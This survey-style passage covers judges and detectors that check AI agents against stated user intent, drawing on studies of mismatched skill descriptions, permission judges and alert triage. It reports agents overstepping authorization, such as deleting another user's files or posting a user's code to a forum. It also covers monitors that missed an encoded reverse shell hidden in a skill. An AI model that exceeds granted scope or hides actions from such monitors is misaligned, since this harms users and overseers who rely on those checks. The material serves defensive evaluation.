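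The rate of mismatch depends heavily on how much detail a tester expects a description to contain. Wu and colleagues, who report 80% for skills, count any difference across 29 capabilities in a whole package, including unused permissions. Shi and colleagues, who report 9.93% for tools, check whether one tool's description fits its function and side effects. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't mean that skill descriptions are eight times less accurate than tool descriptions.

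Most of these mismatches have ordinary explanations. In the most common type in DCIChecker's results, at 35.4%, the description includes a feature the code doesn't have. Some developers describe planned features, and others change the code without updating the text. About 60% of the inconsistent tools are on 8.3% of the servers, probably because developers reuse templates. One tool described as providing local weather forecasts fetched exchange rates, which looks more like a copying mistake than an attack.

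The kind of behavior a skill leaves undeclared is a better clue to malice than the presence of a mismatch. In the classification by Wu and colleagues, 10% of deviations involving file access looked adversarial, compared with 56% of those involving credentials and 96% of those involving instructions meant to control the agent, such as telling it to hide its actions. A mismatch can also be harmful without being an attack. Shi and colleagues found a tool that offered to convert a "local PDF file" but uploaded the file to an outside service, which matters to the user even if the developer didn't mean to hide it.

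DCIChecker's results also show how much the wording of the question affects a judge's answers. On 400 manually checked pairs of descriptions and code, the model caught only 47% of the inconsistencies when asked whether each pair was consistent. When asked whether each pair was *inconsistent*, it caught all of them, but its precision fell from 96% to 79%. DCIChecker asks both questions and has the model settle any disagreement between the answers, which brought precision to 96% and recall to 97%.

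That recall is probably higher than DCIChecker would achieve in ordinary use, because Shi and colleagues chose half of the 400 pairs from those it had already flagged. Among the 200 pairs it had passed, people found 5 inconsistencies. At that rate, it would have missed nearly 400 inconsistencies in the full collection, for a recall of about 83%.

Both studies judge code, not running behavior, so they can't tell whether an upload they flag would ever happen.

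### Checking what an agent says and does

Running the software avoids some of these problems. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) introduces AgentTrust, which tests AI agents against their agent cards, the documents that describe each agent's skills to other agents. For an agent that offers current weather conditions, AgentTrust generates questions within that scope, such as "What's the weather in Paris?", and requests outside it, such as scheduling a meeting. It also generates near-miss questions, such as how much snow Boston got last winter, which are about weather but not current conditions.

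A model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance with the card. Separately, software looks up which tools the agent called and adjusts the score:

| What the record of tool calls shows | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No violation | The model's score stands |
| A declared tool used for a question outside the scope | Score halved |
| No tool used where the agent normally uses one | Score set to zero |
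| A tool that fits no declared skill | Score set to zero, along with the agent's overall score |

The second check matters when an agent's words and actions differ. An agent might call a tool it never declared and then politely refuse the request, and a judge that read only the reply would score it highly. An agent might also answer a question about the weather in Tokyo from general knowledge. The reply may sound reasonable, but the card implies that the agent uses live data.

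Red Hat reports that violations cluster around near-miss questions but gives no error rates, so AgentTrust's design is useful, but there is little evidence yet that it is accurate. AgentTrust learns which tools are normal from the in-scope questions, so a short test may miss a legitimate tool that the agent rarely needs. A model decides whether each tool fits a declared skill, and one mistake could reduce an honest agent's overall score to zero. AgentTrust also appears to check which tools an agent calls but not their arguments. If a backup agent declared an upload tool, it could probably send the archive to the wrong host and still pass.

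### Vague requests

Unlike ScopeBench requests, ordinary requests often don't state their limits. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the judges built into three coding agents on tasks such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove stale experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose files it could delete. The benchmark's answer allowed deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the judge approved.

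The judges approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. None was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorized one. However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. A judge could only have guessed those rules, so the results reflect missing information in the requests at least as much as weaknesses in the judges.

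Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the missing limits, for example that the agent may delete only development files that belong to one named user and one project. They resubmitted the same actions, and both kinds of error fell:

| Judge | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
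| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures come from repeated runs, so Claude Code's figure differs from the 54% above. On three occasions its judge approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions, so its verdicts on vague requests were also unstable.

Stronger models didn't solve the problem. A stronger model in Codex approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the default model. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's approvals fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage of checking and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked far more legitimate work with this model.

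Extra facts helped only when the judge knew the rules. Yang and colleagues ran nine models through one common procedure and measured the share of out-of-scope actions they approved:

| Information besides the request and earlier calls | Original request | Request with stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 9% |
| Tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| Tool outputs and details of each target, such as its owner | 59% | 1% |

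Knowing that a file belongs to someone else helps the judge only if the request excludes other people's files. But a rule about ownership is hard to apply to a command that contains only a job number, because the owner's name may appear only in an earlier output.

The best way to deal with vagueness is therefore to state the limits in the request or in a standing policy, and to ask the user when the limits are unclear. Stating them helps the agent as well as the judge. When Yang and colleagues reran whole tasks with the added sentences, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a statement of the permitted scope, and the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped rose from zero to 17.1%.

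Real statements of intent will be less complete than the experiment's, which came from the benchmark's answer key. Asking the user can fill some of the gaps. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. It may still overstate the benefit of asking, because the simulated user was always available and answered consistently.

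### Necessary steps that nobody mentioned

A judge that allowed only the steps named in a request would block most useful work. For example, an agent told to "pay the bill from bills.txt" has to use an account number that the user never typed. The judge in *Agent-Sentry* allows a value from the file's normal content but blocks one from a passage containing instructions for the agent. *ToolFence* (2026), another defense for agents, labels each argument as coming from the user, a tool or the agent's model. Its judge accepts a tool's value as support for a call only if the user asked the agent to get the value from that tool.

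Tracing values doesn't settle whether the action itself is acceptable. What Anthropic's rules allow depends largely on the possible damage. Reading and searching need no verdict, and neither do edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo. Installing a package that the project already lists is also allowed. But "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them. Qu and colleagues similarly count an action as overstepping only if the request doesn't authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive location.

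Even with these rules, the judge in Anthropic's tests missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but interpreted something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says the judge targets actions that are irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside the user's environment, so these figures reflect how well it detects danger as well as mismatches with the user's intent.

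In the study by Yang and colleagues, Codex's judge, which rates authorization and risk separately, made a different mistake. Even with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized and medium-risk, usually because they seemed small or reversible.

A sensible rule is to allow an unmentioned step if the task needs it, its values come from the user or a source the user chose, and the user can easily undo it. Deleting data, publishing something or affecting other people should require clearer permission. In a case from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to diagnose an error and consult a forum. The agent has to read the forum but doesn't have to post the user's code there, so the judge should block the post.

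### Purposes that change midway

Suppose a user asks for a backup to one host and later adds, "Send a copy to Priya's server too." An upload to Priya's server matches the stated intent only if it happens after the second message. A judge therefore needs to know the order of messages and actions as well as their content.

At ScopeJudge's "Intent" level, the judge gets only the user's latest message. In this example, the judge would be told about Priya's server but not the original host. Anthropic's judge gets all the user's messages, which avoids that problem, but it must then decide whether a new instruction adds to an old one or replaces it. Anthropic also warns against treating approval of one action as approval of similar actions later.

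Delegation can change what the user appears to have asked for. When an agent gives part of a job to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, and any task it assigns looks authorized. Anthropic runs its judge when the first agent delegates, while the judge can still compare the instruction with the user's request. The judge then reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first.

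There is little evidence on how well judges handle changes of intent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user had a fixed intent, while real people change their preferences and negotiate. The most reasonable approach for now is to judge each action against all the user's messages up to that point and to accept changes of intent only from the user. When the intent comes from a published description, the equivalent is to repeat the comparison whenever the code or the description changes.

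### Broad or false descriptions

A developer who wants to avoid a mismatch can declare more capabilities. If a skill declares all 29 capabilities in the scheme used by Wu and colleagues, A \ D is empty whatever the code does. Their method would still report a deviation because D \ A would be large, but the skill would look much like the many harmless ones with copied permission lists. Vague wording has a similar effect. In a synthetic test by Shi and colleagues, DCIChecker caught only 26 of 40 descriptions that were too vague, such as "Process local files", but at least 38 of 40 for each other type of mismatch.

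A false description can also make harmful code look legitimate. Wu and colleagues examined a real skill for editing presentations in which one line of a long program opened a reverse shell every 30 seconds. The line was encoded to hide its meaning. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged the skill safe, even when given a list of its undeclared capabilities. Sonnet's explanation was that the capabilities were "all necessary for its core functionality".

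Wu and colleagues deal with this by letting a fixed rule overrule the judge when code analysis finds a high risk. In a test on 906 skills, their system caught 93% of the malicious ones, compared with 69% for a single call to the same model. It also flagged 2.2% of the harmless skills, compared with 0.6% for the single call. Of the 44 malicious skills collected from real sources, it caught 28 and the single call caught 14. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rule and how much from the extra evidence.

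Another option is to ask the judge about purpose and safety separately. The prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) has the judge check whether the agent stayed within the request, and then whether it did anything unsafe, even if the user wanted it. The prompt also says that the user's consent is not enough to show that an action is safe. The separate safety check would catch an agent that writes ransomware on request.

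Where possible, the statement of intent should come from someone other than the party under suspicion. A user's request or an administrator's policy can set the limits, but the developer's description is a claim to check. For example, a user who asks an agent to edit slides has not authorized it to connect to an unknown host, even if the developer's description of the skill declares network access.

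## How do these judges compare with conventional detectors?

Researchers have compared language models with conventional detectors mainly on whether activity is malicious, not on whether it matches a stated intent. The best conventional detectors identify malicious activity well when they have clean past records from the same machines. Using a language model to filter their alerts removes most of the false alarms but also many of the real attacks.

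### Comparing at the same alert budget

Any detector can catch more attacks by raising more alarms. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested eleven families of detection methods on a simulated company. Signatures found 73% of the attacks, more than nearly every other method, but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking one day's false alarms would take 387 hours. When Canale allowed only 100 false alarms a day, the same signatures found 1% of the attacks.

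A fair comparison gives every method the same alert budget, which is the number of false alarms analysts can handle per day. Canale sorts each method's alerts by score, moves down the list until the false alarms exceed ten a day, and counts the attacks found up to that point.

A detector's own threshold is a poor substitute for a budget. Some provenance detectors raise an alarm when an item scores higher than all N harmless validation items. Moon and colleagues point out that if harmless test items come from the same distribution, each has a 1/(N + 1) chance of exceeding that threshold. M harmless test items therefore produce about M/(N + 1) false alarms, however good the detector is. A million harmless test items would produce about 10 false alarms with a validation set of 100,000 and about 100 with a set of 10,000. In one case, using less validation data raised the median number of false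 alarms from 2 to 464, although the trained detector and its test scores stayed the same.

### Conventional detectors in Canale's simulator

The simulator imitates infrastructure that Google has described in public papers. It simulates 200 employees with 343 devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. Together they produce about 415,000 events a day in 35 log sources, from laptops' domain look-ups to system calls in the data center. Canale added 26 types of attack, such as a service reading whole tables of user data, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs. Each detector learned from the first 12 hours of a run. The table gives averages over ten simulated worlds.

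| Method | False alarms a day at its own threshold | Recall at its own threshold | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Correlation rules | 4,310 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Behavior baselines | 317 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Tuned correlation rules | 62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 30 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Tuned rarity-weighted fusion | 11 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
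| Tuned graph fusion | 19 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Fusion combines weak signals from rules and baselines into a risk score r for each person, device or service. A new signal with weight w changes the risk to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). In the rarity-weighted version, w = s / (1 + f/10), where s is the signal's score and f is how many times a day its rule fires. If s is 0.8, a rule that fires twice a day gives a weight of 0.67, while one that fires 1,000 times a day gives 0.008. Two signals with a weight of 0.67 raise the risk from 0 to 0.89, above the alert level of 0.7. The risk then halves every six hours.

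Graph fusion also passes 40% of a signal's weight to linked items, for example from a laptop to its owner. This helps most when an attack leaves evidence in several systems. It raised recall within the budget from 0.62 to 0.81 on attacks that crossed two or more layers of the infrastructure, but made almost no difference on other attacks.

The "tuned" methods ignore rules that fired on the same person or machine during harmless activity in the first 12 hours. Tuning greatly reduced false alarms, but recall was high only on familiar attacks. Canale wrote ten of the attack types after finalizing the rules. At its own threshold, tuned graph fusion found 97% of the older types and 30% of the newer ones, while tuned rules fell from 85% to 22%. Since Canale wrote the attacks, the rules and the simulator, the results on the newer types are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar attacks.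 The simulator also logs every layer and links nearly every event to the right person or machine, which favors fusion.

Canale's measure uses the correct labels to find the point where each method reaches ten false alarms. In a stricter test, he set thresholds on three worlds and applied them to the other seven. Tuned graph fusion still found 71% of the attacks, but it averaged 10.9 false alarms a day and exceeded ten on three of the seven worlds. Choosing a threshold in advance can therefore preserve most of the recall, but it doesn't guarantee staying within the false-alarm budget.

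The budget also leaves out the time analysts spend on real alarms. Canale simulated a team that opens only the ten highest-scored case files a day, each containing one day's alerts about one person, device or service. The team found 46% of the attacks with tuned graph fusion, 25% with tuned rules and 21% with tuned rarity-weighted fusion. Graph fusion still ranked first, but rules moved ahead of rarity-weighted fusion. All three shares are low partly because the simulated company has about 35 attacks a day.

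### Filtering the alerts with a language model

Canale then used language models to triage the alerts from rarity-weighted fusion. For each alert, the model received up to 25 events and some background, such as an employee's role and usual hours or a service's permitted outside connections. This background partly describes what a person or service is supposed to do, but the model's task was still to judge whether the activity was malicious. A verdict of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

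The scored part of the test lasted a day and a half and contained 73 attacks. Fusion found 39 of them and raised 114 alerts, 49 of which were false.

| Method | False alarms a day | Recall | Precision | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion alone | 32.7 | 0.53 | 0.57 | – |
| Fusion, then Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Fusion, then Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 17 of 39 (44%) |

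The figures imply that Gemini 4 closed 71 of the 114 alerts, which shortened the queue by 62%. Of the closed alerts, 44 were false alarms, nine in ten of all false alarms, and 27 belonged to attacks. A larger share of the remaining alerts was real, but 12 attacks had no open alert left. A count of closed alerts would make this look like a success, and analysts would not notice the missed attacks because they don't read closed alerts.

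Counting the wrongly closed alerts isn't enough either, because some attacks trigger several alerts and others only one. In another version of the test, the rarest and most severe signals bypassed Gemini 4 and went straight to analysts. The model wrongly closed 22 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, compared with 21 in the ordinary version, but only 9 attacks were lost instead of 12. A tester has to check whether any of the alerts for each attack stayed open.

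This kind of filter can't raise recall, because it receives only what fusion has already flagged, so it should be compared with a stricter threshold on fusion itself. In two similar simulated worlds, fusion without a model found 36% and 45% of the attacks within ten false alarms a day. Gemini 4's 37% at 3.3 false alarms a day may be somewhat better, but it was measured in a different world. A better conventional detector made a larger difference. In the same world as the triage test, tuned graph fusion found 67% of the attacks within ten false alarms a day without a model.

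The loss could still be acceptable to a small team. Suppose these rates hold at a real company that suffers one attack a month. Gemini 4 would leave about 100 false alarms a month, and there would be a 37% chance that the attack is among the alerts. Fusion alone would leave about 980 false alarms, with a 53% chance. A team that can read only 100 alerts a month might reasonably prefer Gemini 4, although tuned graph fusion would probably be better than either.

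Background information helped the models. Without it, flash-lite's recall fell from 0.30 to 0.21, and false alarms did not decrease. Letting Gemini 4 look up further events raised its recall from 0.37 to 0.41 but also raised false alarms from 3.3 to 9.3 a day. Canale got much better results from a complete pipeline that limits which alerts the model may close.

### Results on real logs

Conventional detectors did far worse on real records than in the simulator. Canale ran several of them on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included 169 cases left by a team of authorized attackers. Behavior baselines found 37% of the cases but raised 32,000 false alarms a day, because legitimate users constantly log in to machines they have never used before. Rarity-weighted fusion raised about three alerts a day and found none of the cases. Canale found cases within the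 budget only after adding a graph neural network as an extra signal, which produced one correct alert covering 19 of them.

Fusion needs evidence from several systems, but the laboratory's data contains only logins. The DARPA records from the CADETS machine are richer. Graph fusion found all three labeled attacks there, but with 109 false alarms a day. No method found any of them with ten or fewer false alarms a day.

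The language models in *HIDBench* found parts of attacks on the same machine with an average precision of 0.72, but they read data only from short periods around known attacks. Canale used language models for triage only on simulated data, so it is unclear how much they would help with real alerts.

### Orthrus and Velox beside the HIDBench models

HIDBench also quotes scores for the provenance detectors Orthrus and Velox. Both learn from attack-free logs to predict the type of each event, such as a read or a write, from the processes, files or addresses it connects. If a mail server that normally only reads a folder starts running programs from it, the prediction is likely to be wrong. The score for each process, file or address is the largest prediction error among its events.

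The detectors use different information to make the prediction. Velox applies a simple linear model to each item's own attributes, such as its type and name. Orthrus also uses a memory of earlier events and information from neighboring items in the provenance graph. Jiang and colleagues designed it to reconstruct the path of the attack as well. Velox comes from *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, in which Bilot, Jiang and colleagues reimplemented eight detectors and concluded that such systems were not ready for practical use, despite near-perfect published results.

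The table gives average precision on the two DARPA exercises. The last two rows are averages of the individual scores in HIDBench.

| Detector | E3 (2018) | E5 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Orthrus | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Velox | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Nine language models, average | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.85 | 0.33 |

On E5, the language models are far behind Orthrus on average, and even Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine, has lower precision than Orthrus. On E3, the models are about level with Velox and ahead of Orthrus.

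These scores don't show which approach is better, because the setups differ in ways that favor different sides. Orthrus and Velox train on clean logs from the machines they later monitor, while the language models have no record of normal behavior on those machines. But Orthrus and Velox score complete test periods, not just the hours around an attack. Their published scores are also probably too high, because their developers used test labels to choose which version to report. Precision doesn't account for missed attacks. Guerra and colleagues excluded E5 from their own comparison because they knew of no public audit of its labels.

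Moon and colleagues ranked items with Orthrus and Velox without using test labels to choose the version. On E3 CADETS, an average of about 7 of Orthrus's top 100 items and 5 of Velox's were malicious. On E3 THEIA, the averages were 3 for Orthrus and 10 for Velox. With either detector's list on CADETS, an analyst would have had to inspect more than 1,100 items on average to find at least one from every attack. Results varied widely between versions. A corrected version of Velox that encoded file paths differently had perfect attack detection precision on CADETS.

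A fairer test would give a language model and the conventional detectors the same clean logs and count the attacks each finds within the same number of alerts. *PIDSMaker* (2026) offers a starting point, since it runs eight provenance detectors on the same prepared data and labels. The test should also include a simple baseline, the list of familiar program names that Guerra and colleagues used. Their larger detector clearly improved on the other trained detectors only on THEIA, which has the most complete and varied text fields. A language model might also need such fields to show an advantage.

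Local training may help language models too. Canale trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on labeled alerts from simulated worlds, leaving out the ten newer attack types. After two passes through the data, the model wrongly closed 13% of 83 alerts about the omitted types, compared with 54% for flash-lite. It correctly closed 89% of false alarms, compared with 93% for flash-lite. The training and test alerts came from the same simulator, so the benefit would probably be smaller on a real network.

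### Tracking sensitive data through a sandbox

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, compared a language model with a different kind of detector. Their system, SkillDetonate, runs an agent skill in a sandbox and follows what happens to sensitive data:

1. An agent carries out the skill's instructions as it would for an ordinary user.
2. When anything tries to read a sensitive file, such as a private login key, the sandbox returns a made-up marker instead of the contents.
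3. The system follows the marker through the agent's text and through files and processes. If a process reads marked data, every file it later writes is also marked, so compressing or encrypting the data doesn't hide where it came from.
4. Fixed rules give the verdict. Marked data must not reach a host outside an approved list, the skill may write only to approved folders, and it may not install or run programs from untrusted sources.

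The agent's language model operates the skill but doesn't decide whether it is malicious. For comparison, Ji and colleagues gave each skill to the same agent and model and asked directly whether it was malicious. They tested both methods on original skills and on two sets of disguised versions.

| Test | SkillDetonate | Model asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious benchmark skills detected, originals | 98.0% | 55.3% |
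| Malicious benchmark skills detected, all versions | 96.7% | 62.0% |
| Harmless skills flagged, originals | 2% | 0% |
| Harmless skills flagged, all versions | 2% | 14% |
| Real malicious skills detected, originals | 87.6% | 84.1% |
| Real malicious skills detected, all versions | 87.3% | 73.4% |
| Average time per skill | 153 seconds | 38 seconds |

SkillDetonate's headline result of 97% detection at a 2% false-positive rate comes from the benchmark, where it leads the direct question by 35 percentage points. The paper's introduction describes this lead as detecting "62% more", but 62% is the direct question's own detection rate. The false-positive rates are based on only 50 harmless skills, each in three versions. Nearly all of the direct question's false alarms came from one disguised version, and none came from the originals.

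SkillDetonate's lead is much smaller on real skills. On the 622 originals, it caught about 22 more than the direct question did, but the direct question took a quarter of the time. Ji and colleagues left out 81 real malicious skills whose attacks they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If those counted as misses, SkillDetonate's detection rate would be about 78%. The exclusion probably favors SkillDetonate, because a model that only reads a skill doesn't need its attack to run.

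A conventional scanner from Cisco did better than both on the real originals, catching 98.6%, but caught only about 10% of the disguised versions. Matching known patterns is therefore useful as a quick first check but is a poor final safeguard against an author who expects it.

Tracking where data went mainly helped avoid false alarms on harmless skills. When Ji and colleagues removed this step, detection on the benchmark barely changed, but the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%. Many legitimate skills read a sensitive file or connect to the internet, so either action alone is much weaker evidence of harmful behavior than the file's contents reaching an unapproved host.

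Most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills occurred because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. Others involved a host that no longer existed or an account that the sandbox lacked. A language model that reads the skill could catch some of these, since the instruction is suspicious even if the agent never carries it out. Using both methods would probably catch more than either alone, but also raise more false alarms.

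### Which cases favor each approach

Conventional detectors are better at recognizing fixed patterns and comparing quantities. In Canale's simulator, signatures caught 90% of attacks inside containers, where a single system call can reveal an attack. His other methods at first missed bulk copying visible in only one log. He then added baselines for how much each account reads from each table at each hour, and a related baseline for copying between sites. Together, these found 29 of 39 such attacks with no additional false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised false alarms on nightly backups. A language model that reads a few events has no record of normal volumes unless another program supplies it. Decision trees trained on plenty of labeled data also beat small language models on the UNSW-NB15 network flows.

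A language model is more useful when there are no attack-free logs from the machine, or when the evidence is in readable commands and instructions. It can start working on an unfamiliar server immediately, whereas Orthrus and Velox first need a period of attack-free activity. It can also recognize that a strange command is part of a plausible repair job, although the attacks missed in Canale's triage test show that plausible explanations can be wrong.

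The strongest reason to use a language model is that it can read a stated intent, but Canale, HIDBench, and Ji and colleagues did not test this advantage against conventional detectors. If the intent can be written as an exact list, a language model may be unnecessary. For "nightly backup to that host", a rule that compares the destination with the approved address takes less computation and is more reliable. SkillDetonate's list of approved hosts works this way, and it would flag a legitimate backup of sensitive files only if someone had forgotten to add the host. For a request such as "clean up my old experiment files, but leave anything the team still needs", nobody can write the complete list in advance. A language model is a better fit here, and conventional software can still supply facts such as who owns each file and when someone last opened it.

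## Can the judge's stated confidence be trusted?

A judge's confidence can help rank cases but is rarely safe to read as a probability. A score that is accurate on a balanced test set can be a hundred times too high on live data, and a model trained on known attacks can be very confident that a new kind of attack is harmless. Most of the evidence comes from judgments of malice or from general question answering, though one comparison of judges on agent traces does include the user's request.

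### Calibration and ranking

A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the n verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each bin b by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|

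The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (c − y)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the Brier score also measures how well a model separates easy cases from hard ones, which ECE does not. A third measure, AUROC, covers only that separation. It is the chance that a random correct verdict has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect.

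Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It states 0.9 confidence on 60 of them and gets 48 right, and it states 0.6 on the other 40 and gets 24 right. A second judge gives the same verdicts but states 0.72 every time, the overall share that are correct.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 verdicts, 0.6 on 40 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| 0.72 on every verdict | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |

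The second judge is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help testers choose which verdicts to check. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside the other two measures. Conversely, dividing all of a judge's scores by ten would ruin its calibration but leave its ranking unchanged. Testers can apply all three measures to p, the probability of a mismatch or an attack, by setting y to 1 when there is one.

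### Words, token probabilities and repeated runs

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) asked ten models for their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 0.89 and had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.50. The ECE of the other nine ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. In Canale's alert triage test, the confidences stated by two Gemini models had Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18, where lower is better and stating 0.5 every time gives 0.25. Conventional detectors are not necessarily better. The risk scores from rarity-weighted fusion had a Brier score of 0.24, although tuned graph fusion reached 0.10.

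Another way to measure the judge's confidence is to use the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. For a yes-or-no question, the score is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). These scores can be as overconfident as the confidence a model states in words. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), which tests decisions in agent loops, scores from Gemma, an open model, averaged 0.98, but its accuracy was 0.79. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can have good next-word probabilities and poor stated confidence, or the reverse, so a test of one is not evidence about the other.

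Some newer models return probabilities directly instead of writing text. TypeSafe AI released the first, JEV, in September 2026 and claimed that its probabilities are calibrated. On the same agent decisions, JEV's expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.8%, compared with 19.1% for Gemma. Clef, a similar model from Cloudflare, was too cautious, with an average confidence of 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.76.

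A tester can also ask the same question several times and use the level of agreement as the confidence. This works only if the model's mistakes vary between runs. When Canale repeated the triage test with Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, the model's verdict on each of the 169 alerts stayed the same. It had wrongly closed 31 of the 59 scored alerts that contained evidence of an attack, so those 31 mistakes would have had a confidence of 100%.

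Rewording the question did not help either. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) asked JEV, Clef and four similar models whether a web request was an attack, wording the yes-or-no question four ways. For every model, escalating on disagreement between the answers as well as on the main score caught fewer attacks than using the main score alone, at the same false-alarm rate.

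### Recalibrating on labeled cases

If a judge's scores rank cases well but are too high or too low, a tester can correct them with labeled examples. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that converts each score into the share of attacks among labeled cases with similar scores. The correction is reliable only if future cases resemble the labeled ones.

To test models on unfamiliar attacks, Kisielewicz and colleagues inserted attacks from seven families into recorded web requests and left one family at a time out of training, recalibration and the choice of thresholds. The models judged whether the requests were malicious, and were given no stated intent to compare them with. One model was ModernBERT, a small text model trained on the six remaining families.

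The clearest failure involved path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the folder a website serves. When ModernBERT was trained without this family of attacks, it gave 37% to 60% of them a probability below 0.05 of being attacks, depending on the training run. Every run caught at least 98.4% of attacks from the families included in training, so a test on only those families would not have revealed the problem. ModernBERT still ranked a path traversal attack above a harmless request about 89% of the time, but many of the attacks had scores that the fitted recalibration curve treated as harmless. Two other types of curve gave similar results.

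JEV and Clef, which weren't trained on these requests, did much better. Leaving a family out of recalibration raised their share of such confident misses by less than half a percentage point. But both models may have seen these public attacks during their original training, so the comparison doesn't show how they would handle a kind of attack they hadn't seen.

Good calibration on one dataset also doesn't guarantee it on another. JEV's own probabilities had an ECE of 0.08 on these web requests, but on a different dataset of synthetic requests, JEV gave 91.8% of the harmless ones an attack probability above 0.5. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found a median ECE of 0.028 across 22 general datasets, but JEV was overconfident on 20 of them. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) concludes that anyone automating decisions with such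 a model has to validate it on the task itself.

Porcedda (2026) points out in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* that most tests check how often a model's preferred answer is right, not whether the probability of every option is correct. His dataset consists of true-or-false questions whose exact probabilities are known by construction. JEV's answers are consistent with the model having a third option, "I don't know", that it can't express. A judge of telemetry needs such an option, like the "Unknown" label in *SkillConsist*.

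An average can also hide the errors that matter most. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026) reports that log anomaly detectors often have a confidence above 0.9 when they miss an anomaly. This is partly because anomalies are rare. If 10 of 1,000 logs are abnormal and a detector calls all 1,000 normal with a confidence of 0.99, it is perfectly calibrated but misses all ten. High confidence in missed anomalies is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration by itself, but it is a good reason to report them separately.

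### Correcting for the base rate

A simple formula adapts a score from a balanced test set to the real base rate, if only the mix of cases changes. Let s be a score calibrated on balanced data and b the share of real cases that are mismatches. The corrected probability p satisfies

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × b / (1 − b)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If one case in 1,000 is a mismatch, the formula multiplies those odds by 1/999 to get about 0.009, so p is about 0.9%. Kisielewicz and colleagues give the same figure for attacks. The table shows results for other scores, including at the 7.7% rate of scope violations in Caldwell and colleagues' benchmark.

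| Score on balanced data | 7.7% are mismatches | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 89% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The correction can also raise a score. If 80% of cases are mismatches, as with the agent skills Wu and colleagues studied, a score of 0.9 becomes 97%.

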